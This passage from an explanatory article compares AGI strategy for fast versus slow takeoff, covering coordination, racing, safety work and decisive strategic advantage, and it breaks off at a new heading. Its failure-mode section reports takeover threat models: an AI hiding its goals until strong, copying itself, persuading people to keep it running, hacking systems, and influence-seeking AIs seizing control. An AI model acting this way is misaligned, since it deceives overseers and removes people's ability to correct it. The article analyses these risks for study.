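# AGI strategy in an unchanged world and in a world already transformed by AI

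## Two accounts of the world in which AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. AGI strategy is the study of what developers, governments and funders should do about such systems, mostly before any exist. Much of it concerns coordination and racing. Coordination means formal or tacit agreements between developers or states on how fast to build AI and with what safeguards. Racing means building quickly, mainly to reach AGI before a rival, and accepting less safety to do so. The rest concerns investment in safety, which is how much time, money or capability a developer should give up to make a system safer.

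Good choices about AGI depend partly on what the world looks like when it arrives, and people who work on the subject have pictured very different worlds. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on the website The Sideways View, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the disagreement was mostly about the period before AGI. He expected weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before AGI arrived, and so imagined AGI strategies playing out "in a world where everything is already going crazy". He thought others imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

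"Transformed world" and "unchanged world" are shorthand for the two pictures. An "unchanged" world is one in which AI has had only modest effects on society before AGI appears, whatever else has changed since 2018.

### The basic terms

People use most of the terms in this debate loosely, especially AGI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discussed his claim in January 2026. Cotra and many others who worry about catastrophic risk disagreed with it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, finds the term almost useless and prefers to name narrower milestones, such as AI that does all AI research itself, or AI that no longer needs people for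 energy and chips.

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar definition and is the usual reference for the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, gives Bostrom's meaning of DSA as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The level of technology required changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

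Holding a DSA also differs from using one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, stresses in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try a takeover, or might try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom separately asks whether the leading project would use its DSA to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

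Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human level. Writers have used several different criteria for calling it fast or slow. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its effect on the world grows, which can be slower if adoption lags. Belief in an intelligence explosion (AI progress that accelerates because AI does the AI research) does not distinguish those who expect a fast takeoff from those who expect a slow one, since Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, thought an explosion very likely.

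A project's or country's lead is how far it is ahead of the next one in calendar time, accumulated ideas or capability. These measures can give different results. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's technology to others through sale, copying, publication, theft or independent rediscovery.

### Why a "slow" takeoff means larger effects sooner

Christiano's essay defends slow takeoff, a label that misleads many people who meet it. The argument has two steps. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a machine than the machine itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AGI before anybody has the real one. And a slightly worse AGI would already produce growth and military capability almost as great. Large changes therefore begin before AGI. On the fast view weaker systems matter little next to the real thing, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at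 30%. (At 3,000% a year, output doubles every ten or eleven weeks.)

If we hold fixed the date at which superintelligence arrives, the years just before it contain much more AI-driven change on the slow view than on the fast one. In this sense, slow takeoff brings larger effects sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading defender of the fast view, called this phrasing disingenuous in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of a long online debate. He objected that the date is not fixed but depends on how AI capability scales, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later, counting from the present. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Christiano's main point. AGI strategy depends on the state of the world when AGI arrives, so the relevant timing is how long before AGI the effects come, not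 how long from now.

The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that people will take "slow" to mean "a long way off", and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Even Christiano's slow takeoff is quick by ordinary standards. He expected years, rather than months or decades, between AI that produces something like 50% annual growth and AI that produces 100%.

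### A test in terms of world output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Output that doubles in *T* years grows on average by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means growth of just under 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% annual growth. In Christiano's intermediate phase, the world economy would therefore grow almost seven times as fast as it does now for four years before growth accelerated further.

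The word "before" means that the four-year doubling has to finish first. Suppose output stands at 100, grows 3% a year for three years to reach 109, and then doubles to 218 in the fourth. Output has more than doubled in four years, but only because those years include the one-year doubling, so the case counts as fast. In a slow case, output might grow from 100 to 119, 141, 168 and then 200 over four years, and only afterwards double to 400 in a single year.

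Christiano used economic output as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. Although he forecast a slow takeoff, he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Yudkowsky's objection

On Yudkowsky's view, world output would give no warning of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's main forecast is that output keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so there is never a year of 3,000% growth. Yudkowsky is willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling of output, but expects no four-year doubling before it.

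Some of the reasons require no jump in AI capability. Yudkowsky observes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that does the design in an hour adds little to output. Self-driving software doesn't help the economy until regulators allow it on the road. An AI that can hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators also has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in behaviour. These reasons all concern the link between AI capability and economic output, so they would weaken the test even if Christiano were right that capability grows smoothly.

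Yudkowsky also doubts that progress will be smooth. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the effect on their surroundings. Christiano had anticipated this example in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused, whereas AI developers are looking for usefulness and will make such improvements as they find them. Yudkowsky answered that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either, yet a small change in design produced nuclear engineers, which suggests that very broadly capable designs can be found by accident. The exchange establishes that a jump is possible, but it gives much less reason to expect one when developers are constantly trying to make AI more useful. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee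 analogy deserves little weight.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reached a similar conclusion about the test without assuming a jump. Kokotajlo argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, and that it could come years before or after growth speeds up. A single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to steer a political faction from behind the scenes, but speeding up the whole economy takes cheap systems, new factories and time.

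The historical parallel in that essay is European empire. By 1700 Europeans dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, yet world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The comparison is loose, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on it. He later reported that Christiano was not convinced, partly because Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Firms could then deploy them widely enough to raise growth in the months or years before much better versions appeared.

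### Cotra's yardstick

Cotra proposed a different measure in early 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. One year of progress is defined as the average yearly improvement that scientists and engineers have made in computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the last 20 years. The measure is how many of these years of progress each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of those scientists.

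On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself through software alone until it is vastly superhuman, which takes months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires physical automation of everything that goes into AI, so it takes years, and people see physical signs of it before the fully automated scientist exists. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research will make progress modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions, since people who define AGI as a less capable system will date its arrival earlier and count a longer takeoff.

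The yardstick converts a lead in months into a lead in technology. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the follower's deficit is half a year multiplied by the average pace over the latest six months. At the recent pace, that is half a year of progress, too little for most armies to notice. At 20 years of progress per calendar year it is a decade, and at 400 it is two centuries. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a centuries-long lead in weapons technology. This calculation tends to overstate the leader's advantage because it ignores diffusion and the time needed to turn designs into weapons.

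In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said there was a meaningful chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, instead of 25. That figure does not convert neatly into the yardstick, because progress was far slower for most of the last 10,000 years than in the last 20. It does show how large the disagreement is, and the 80,000 Hours transcript of the interview describes a 1,000-fold disagreement about AI's effect on growth.

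The yardstick gives no better early warning than output does, because on the fast view neither changes much until very late. It is useful for showing how valuable a lead would be.

### Two questions and four combinations

Whether AI has transformed the world before AGI arrives and whether anyone's lead is decisive are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are coherent. Christiano's original contrast joins the two questions, because its unchanged world includes a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Kokotajlo's list of what matters in a takeoff treats "craziness", meaning many important things happening fast in an unfamiliar strategic landscape, as a separate item from the spread of AI capability across many projects.

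In the classic case, AGI arrives in an unchanged world and one party gains a decisive lead. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and creates a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price the AGI doesn't change the economy much, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and it ends up with the advantage instead of the government. The scenario still passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because costs and bottlenecks hold back growth after the contest is over.

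AGI could also arrive in an unchanged world without putting anyone decisively ahead. A company could build AGI and sell versions of it, adapted to each buyer's goals, to a range of organisations. Grace points out that the copies together might then be far more capable than humanity and still give no one a DSA, because different parties would control them. In a guest contribution to the same 2014 page, Christiano thought that new technologies normally spread. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano considered conceivable but unlikely.

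"Plan A", a proposal that Kokotajlo discussed in a July 2026 interview, would produce a transformed world in which no one has a decisive lead. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and spread the technology's power widely. Even so, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and change during the slowdown feels faster than in any other period of human history.

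A project could also gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in a transformed world. Christiano allowed from the start that a 12-month lead in AGI might be enough even after a slow takeoff, but he argued that the world would by then be moving so quickly that gaining this lead would be about as hard as getting airplanes 30 years before anyone else. Kokotajlo is more confident that such leads suffice, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he puts the lead that would probably be enough at somewhere between 0.3 and 3 years. Faster progress reduces the number of months a project needs to be ahead, but on Christiano's account it also makes each month harder to gain.

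## What each account implies for coordination, racing and safety work

The changes weaker AI has already made affect what governments will believe and what safety researchers can test before AGI arrives. What developers are racing for depends on whether a lead is decisive. Most writers compare only two of the four combinations: an unchanged world with a decisive lead and a transformed world without one.

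### Coordination

In an unchanged world, the parties that matter are a handful of companies and two or three governments, and everyone knows who they are. They could agree on how fast to build, using ministries, courts and treaties that already work. But they would have to agree before anyone could show them the danger. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that if takeoff is fast, the risk of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing. Negotiators would have to promise large concessions on the basis of an argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

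A transformed world provides much more evidence. In a short 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord wrote that a slow takeoff would make the problem look imminent, and that public support for dealing with it could then equal or exceed support for work on climate change. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom also saw advantages in a slow takeoff, arguing in *Superintelligence* that it should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the technical problem.

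Yudkowsky doubts that warning leads to sensible action. His example in Yudkowsky and Christiano is Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves while the US drug regulator kept moving slowly and rich countries, once they had most of their own vaccines, did not rush to build more factories. He suspects that people who expect a transformed world to "freak out" about AI are imagining that everyone else will react as they would. The example does show that public attention doesn't guarantee good policy. But governments also closed borders and paid for vaccines in advance, which they would hardly have done because of a forecast, so visible danger still seems a much better starting point than no visible danger.

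Gradual change could also make people complacent. Each new system that causes no catastrophe looks like evidence that the next one will be harmless too. A sudden danger is easier to handle in one respect, because there is an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A slow takeoff might consist of hundreds of small steps, none of which seems to deserve that kind of scrutiny.

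More parties take part in a transformed world, and their relative power keeps changing. Three developers form three pairs that need to trust each other, while ten form 45. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may disagree about who is ahead. They also say that leaders in a crisis might have to decide quickly while handling huge streams of AI-generated data. An agreement also tends to fix the parties' relative positions, which gives any party that is gaining ground a reason to delay signing.

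In a world already transformed by AI, many firms and voters would depend on the systems that an agreement restricts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have lost the most influence. A restriction therefore needs wide adoption to work, and the incentive to evade it grows with the benefits it gives up.

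Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. Still, a transformed world seems better for reaching a first agreement than for keeping one.

### Racing

Suppose a developer could make its system safer by delaying release for a month, but the delay would raise a rival's chance of arriving first by ten percentage points. If the first to arrive takes everything, the delay reduces the developer's expected winnings by a tenth of the prize. If developers instead earn revenue every month from the models they sell, the delay costs part of one month's revenue, and the developer can try to catch up with its next model. This is the main reason to think the pressure to cut corners on safety is stronger when there is a single prize.

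Even in a race for a single prize, a project that knows it is six months ahead can spend almost six months on safety and still win. But a leader rarely knows how far ahead it is, and a rival that is far behind may take larger risks because it has little to lose. Game theorists have modelled how these incentives change with the number of competitors and with what they know about each other.

The calculation also assumes that arriving first is valuable. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing for a decisive advantage is dangerous in three ways. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. A race could cause a war by speeding up military automation and making each side fear that the other is about to overtake it. And the winner could lose control of its own superintelligence, and then no country would have won. The larger this last risk, the less a developer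 gains by arriving a month earlier with a less safe system, whatever its rivals do. A developer can accept all this and still want to race if it thinks its own system would be safe and its rival's would not.

A visible takeoff could increase some risks of war. Rendall and colleagues say a state might not attack a rival's AI programme because its leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, an attack might not work, and the two leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The evidence that would help states agree could therefore also give one of them a reason to attack.

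Christiano argued from investment incentives that there would not be a single prize. If someone can raise money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train one that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. A series of smaller prizes would therefore come before the large one, and they would already have changed the world by the time anyone was close to it.

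In his reply, also in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that a developer might well deploy a superhuman translator six months before AGI and make a great deal of money, but he thinks everyone still dies. He also thinks that an AI able to transform the world quickly, against the resistance of human bureaucracies, would already be powerful enough to improve itself out of control. The dispute is then about whether a decisive prize follows the smaller ones. Smaller prizes make racing less desperate only if no decisive prize follows, because otherwise the early profits help pay for the race to win it.

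Many people who expect gradual change think that no project can gain a decisive advantage over the others. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases their view before disputing it. They hold that growth will be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, that trade and theft will spread it among many projects, and that coalitions will form against the leader. If they are right, a project that races for world domination is mistaken about what it can win, though it may still race for market share.

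Competition for market share does not end. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand decisions over to AI, and perhaps to go out of business. Each handover would be small, and each firm could truthfully say that its own restraint would change little. The developers might need to hold back once, for some months, in an unchanged world, whereas in a transformed world they would need to keep holding back for as long as AI kept improving.

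### Who does the safety work, and when

Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff mainly because of the safety work it would allow. In 2014 nobody knew what form AGI would take, so work aimed at a particular form might prove useless. In a slow takeoff, later researchers would have a much better idea of that form, which could make their work several times more valuable, and there might be hundreds of times as much of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to keep more developers in contention. They were not sure this was better overall, but thought it would keep something closer to the existing balance of power and make the outcome less dependent on a single system.

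Their advice looks odd at first. People who can influence how AI develops should generally push towards a slow takeoff, but safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. The reason is that hardly anyone else will be there to help in the fast case. If a slow takeoff eventually brings in 200 times as much work, one extra researcher today contributes a share of the total that is 200 times smaller. Provided that additional work has diminishing returns, this researcher makes much more difference in the fast case. (The likelihood of each case matters too.)

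A researcher choosing a technical problem can take the speed of AI takeoff as given, but someone choosing which kind of AI to promote has to consider how that choice affects the speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modelled closely on the brain, which they expected to be hard to understand and control. That would make it a bad kind of AI to have if takeoff will be fast anyway. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, and they thought this might be reason enough to prefer neuromorphic AI.

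A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord on the EA Forum asked whether their conclusion depended on how hard the safety problem is. It does, because if the problem is hopeless in a fast takeoff, an extra researcher working on that scenario achieves nothing. The reply was that this should change the conclusion only modestly, since none of the arguments about difficulty were very robust. That was a fair answer in 2014, but it implies that anyone who later becomes confident that the problem is hopeless in a fast takeoff, or nearly hopeless in a slow one, should revise the advice.

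In his 2022 post, Shlegeris extended the comparison to research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). On the fast view, people who worry about catastrophe do most of this research, and they choose problems much as scientists in other fields do. On the slow view, many alignment problems first appear in ordinary commercial systems and companies assign many people to them, so early researchers need to guess what those people will overlook.

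Shlegeris's example is methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. He had once thought that nobody but their inventors would have come up with these methods. He now expected developers to use the simple versions as a matter of course, and saw the early papers as attempts to find where the methods would fail. So early work keeps some value in a transformed world, but researchers have to forecast what other people will find obvious and when.

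### Whether safety has to work the first time

In an unchanged world, developers get little practice with powerful AI before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Nobody can correct an AI that has already taken over. A transformed world seems to allow trial and error, since people would spend years using AI that is powerful but not yet able to defeat them.

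Yudkowsky does not accept that gradual progress solves the problem. He compares gradual progress to raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn down the city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, its owner has to predict how it will behave as an adult from how it behaved when it was too young to do much harm. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, a pessimist and an optimist, contains the same disagreement. The pessimist says that most AIs that seem aligned while weak will turn on people once they are strong, however long the transition takes. The optimist agrees that this could happen but asks why it should be likely, given how well deep learning generalises from its training data to new cases.

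*What the discontinuity is if not FOOM* notes that several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected to this step, and that Shlegeris found the dragon story unsatisfactory. In response, he distinguishes between AI becoming able to take over and AI starting to want to. If AI systems start plotting while they are still weak, developers have a good chance of catching them and can test remedies. If they become superhuman long before they start plotting, developers have superhuman help with the problem. The worst case is that both changes happen at nearly the same time, which is more likely when progress is fast.

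Yudkowsky replied that many things change between the safe period and the dangerous one, and that developers will foresee only some of them. He thought that even if two-thirds of their solutions still worked after the unforeseen changes, the failure of the rest would be enough to kill everyone. This assumes that each solution is necessary. If developers have several independent safeguards and any one of them can stop a takeover, losing a third of them might not be fatal. But a system actively trying to get past the safeguards could make them fail together.

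Shlegeris seems right that "you can't test the real thing" is not a sufficient argument for doom, since people often move successfully from tests to real use, but Yudkowsky is right that an untested step remains. Gradual progress can make that step smaller only if developers use the time to look for problems and stop when they find them.

AI labour is the other main advantage of a transformed world. Developers could use AI systems with roughly the ability of human researchers to study misalignment, check other systems' work and help align the next generation. In a fast takeoff, such systems exist only briefly or not at all. This approach depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, which becomes harder once the AI understands the subject better than they do.

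### Safe systems that have to compete

Some people think a slow takeoff is worse in one important way, because aligned AI would have stronger opponents. One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay argued that making AI safe probably reduces its capability. In a fast takeoff, an aligned AI only needs to be capable enough to prevent anyone from building a misaligned one, and its strongest potential opponents are humans. In a sufficiently slow takeoff, several superintelligences compete, and some are probably misaligned. The aligned systems then face rivals that gave up no capability for safety.

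A clumsy safety method that uses a lot of computing power might be good enough in an unchanged world but useless in a transformed one, where methods need to be efficient or compulsory. Suppose a safe system needs 30% more computing power than an unsafe one for the same work. In an unchanged world, a project that is well ahead can accept this, finish a little later and still be first. If unsafe systems are already on the market, the owner of the safe one needs the extra computing power for every task, which gives customers, investors and armies a continuing reason to choose an unsafe system.

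Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and he did not expect either kind to do well in the real world, which will be messier than both pictures. He put more trust in plans that work in several simple situations. He suggested that a collection of plans that each work in just one is likely to overfit (to fit particular data so closely that it fails on anything new).

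This advice favours safety methods that need few resources and work reliably the first time, which are the hardest to find. The reader shows that aligned systems face stronger opponents in a slow takeoff, but leaves out that they would also have stronger allies, and that governments would have had time to ban or disarm some of the dangerous systems.

### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

If a slow takeoff is safer, developers might try to bring one about. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI would come soon but take a long time to become much more powerful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) gives the fullest case for this view. "Continuous" means that capability grows without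 sudden jumps. The paper's two writers did not work at OpenAI and were not fully convinced themselves.

The post grants that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even better than short timelines with one, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a slow takeoff being more likely if AGI comes soon. One reason to think so is that coordination might never again be as easy as it was in 2023, when there were only a few leading AI companies, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks.

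The other reason is compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but have not used yet. If a moratorium stopped large training runs for two years while chip factories kept working, the first run after the moratorium could be far larger than the last one before it, and capability might jump. If developers use computing power as it becomes available, less builds up for a sudden leap.

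The post then argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month beforehand, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems, legislators can respond to products that exist, and the public can adapt. This part is the most convincing and follows from much of what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had said. The remaining step is the claim that people could survive such a takeoff by slowing down when tests reveal danger and by using each generation of AI to help align the next. The two writers said they understood this step least well.

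There are several objections to the idea that developers can bring about a slow takeoff by hurrying. One commenter on the post pointed out that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies cannot simply choose it. They have much more control over when AGI arrives. A company that hurries might therefore get both a short timeline and a fast takeoff.

Speeding up AI progress now may also make takeoff itself faster. The money, chips and trained engineers that make takeoff start sooner are still available once it starts, as are AI tools that speed up research. Another commenter roughly estimated that, if better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware, a pause gains six months at the present level of AI and loses about three months at a higher level. On these figures, the pause is worthwhile if a later month is worth less than two present ones. A third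 commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose the equivalent of 30 present months to gain six. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how much later time it loses and how valuable that time is, and nobody has measured either.

In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) refines the overhang argument by dividing the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, developers spend more on each run and use the money more efficiently. The second begins when the leading developer reaches the most it is willing to spend, and runs then grow mainly because hardware gets cheaper. Hurrying through the first phase could make takeoff slower if the dangerous systems appear in the second, but faster if they appear in the first. The spending limit can also rise, because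 investors will pay more for a larger run if the previous one made money.

Forethought, a research organisation, disputes the link between short timelines and slow takeoff more directly. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares full automation of AI research by 2027 with the same development at later dates. If automation comes later, Forethought expects governments and companies to be more used to AI and better able to adopt advanced systems, and it expects progress after automation to be slower. In the 2045 scenario, AI has long been part of the economy. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* adds that the AI safety community would by then have had 20 more years to learn about strategy and build up resources. On this view, long timelines go with a transformed world and short ones with an unchanged world, whereas the case for hurrying depends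 on the opposite.

The case has some force against a badly designed pause that lets chips pile up. It gives much less support to acceleration in general, since a pause could cover chip production as well as training runs. Even the OpenAI version seems to require a slowdown later. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for the leading developers to coordinate and suggested that they might agree to limit the annual growth in AI capability. A company that relies on such a limit has to be confident that its competitors will accept it after several years of racing.

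### How each world typically goes wrong

In an unchanged world, the standard catastrophe is that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage and then its leaders or its AI seize power. Rendall and colleagues describe a seizure by the leaders as a move from anarchy to hierarchy among states, with one on top. For the AI to seize power, it need only have goals that conflict with people's and expect them to interfere. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or hack critical systems to gain bargaining power. There may be few signs beforehand, since such an AI has reason to behave well until it can take control.

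Christiano thinks failure will probably look different. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world in which many organisations use AI and people lose control over time. AI trained by trial and error is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. It's much harder to train AI to help people live well or to prevent crimes that nobody reports. Police forces might therefore suppress complaints and create a false sense of security, while shareholders might get richer on paper but have less and less influence over their companies.

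In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would at first notice such problems and fix them, but eventually the fixes would depend on AI that pursues measurable goals. Many people would sense that something was wrong without agreeing on what it was or when it had started.

A sudden breakdown could follow. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only as long as doing so brings them more of it. Society could meanwhile become so dependent on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which the influence-seeking systems would gain more by taking control than by cooperating. Automated forces might ignore their generals' orders, so a "gradual" transition need not be peaceful. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained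 that readers of such stories tend to forget that every effective army is robotic by this point.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might not be able to reverse course. An employer who catches an employee embezzling can hire someone else. But an employer with 100 billion AI workers may find that the AIs have taken control of the process for choosing replacements. By then, AIs opposed to the change would be doing almost everything in the world.

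Christiano's story depends on AI failing to do what its users intend, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI does what they intend. Economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. If AI does the work, people lose the purchasing power that wages gave them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Even if every firm and ministry had AI that followed its instructions perfectly, people as a whole could still lose influence because the organisations that rely on them least would grow fastest.

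Kulveit and colleagues accept that if voters taxed AI profits and shared the money, people might stay rich for some time, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic power shrank. But people would then depend entirely on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The usual checks might therefore fail together, but the argument does not show that they must, and the historical evidence is thin because no economy has ever been able to do without human labour. The strongest part of the argument is that technical alignment of individual systems would not be enough, so the safety work that might prevent a sudden takeover would do little to solve this problem.

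*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual accounts including this one, says that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But a society in serious disorder might not be able to keep expanding its chip factories and data centres. Disorder could slow the loss of human influence, or produce the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects a sudden breakdown.

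Fast takeoff changes where these failures happen more than what causes them. In Christiano's story, many organisations have deployed AI. This becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster, and he thinks that in a very fast takeoff the same basic problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. Mixed cases are also possible, such as a project seizing power after years of gradual change, when people had already handed over much of what they would need to resist it. The table compares only the two standard cases.

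| | Unchanged world with a decisive lead | Transformed world without one |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Few parties and familiar institutions, but little visible proof | Strong public evidence, but more parties and shifting power |
| Racing | One prize, which a short delay can lose | Many smaller prizes and continuing pressure |
| Safety work | Few people, working early and with little chance to test | Many people and AI systems, working by trial and error |
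| Cost of safety | The leader pays out of its lead | Safe systems pay for as long as unsafe ones compete |
| Typical failure | One project or its AI seizes power | People lose influence gradually, perhaps followed by a breakdown |

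## How long a lead must be to become decisive

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay for AI Impacts that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if progress is gradual and widely shared. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to gain a DSA. His main worry was an unaligned AI taking over from inside the leading project. A project with a well-behaved AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

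### The argument from the industrial era

Kokotajlo first estimated how large a lead would have been decisive in the past. He compared armies from different years using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. His evidence was mostly about weapons. He said that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that warplanes could shoot down aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, although nobody had one.

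He then divided the 30 years by the speed-up. If progress is 10 times as fast, 3 years bring as much change as 30 did before, and if it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years do. Leads of that size are common. In the historical examples Bostrom collected, as Grace summarises them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. An ordinary lead could therefore become decisive if the leader kept it through the few years of takeoff.

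Kokotajlo thought a leader could keep its technology to itself. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. A project could also rely on investors' money for years instead of selling its technology, as DeepMind was doing in 2019. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from one company.

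He also used a simple model to answer the common objection that a project can't overtake the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard then has more ideas available than any other single project, even if its rivals together discover far more.

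The rivals could pool their hoards. Kokotajlo replied that such coalitions are hard to form, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also replied that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. This second reply is weak, because a coalition that includes most of the world is very different from the single dominant project that people fear, as Kokotajlo partly admitted.

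In his closing scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in takeoff. The front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months, but he compares those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and reaching the 30-year mark would require progress at least 60 times as fast as before.

### Leads measured in years and in ideas

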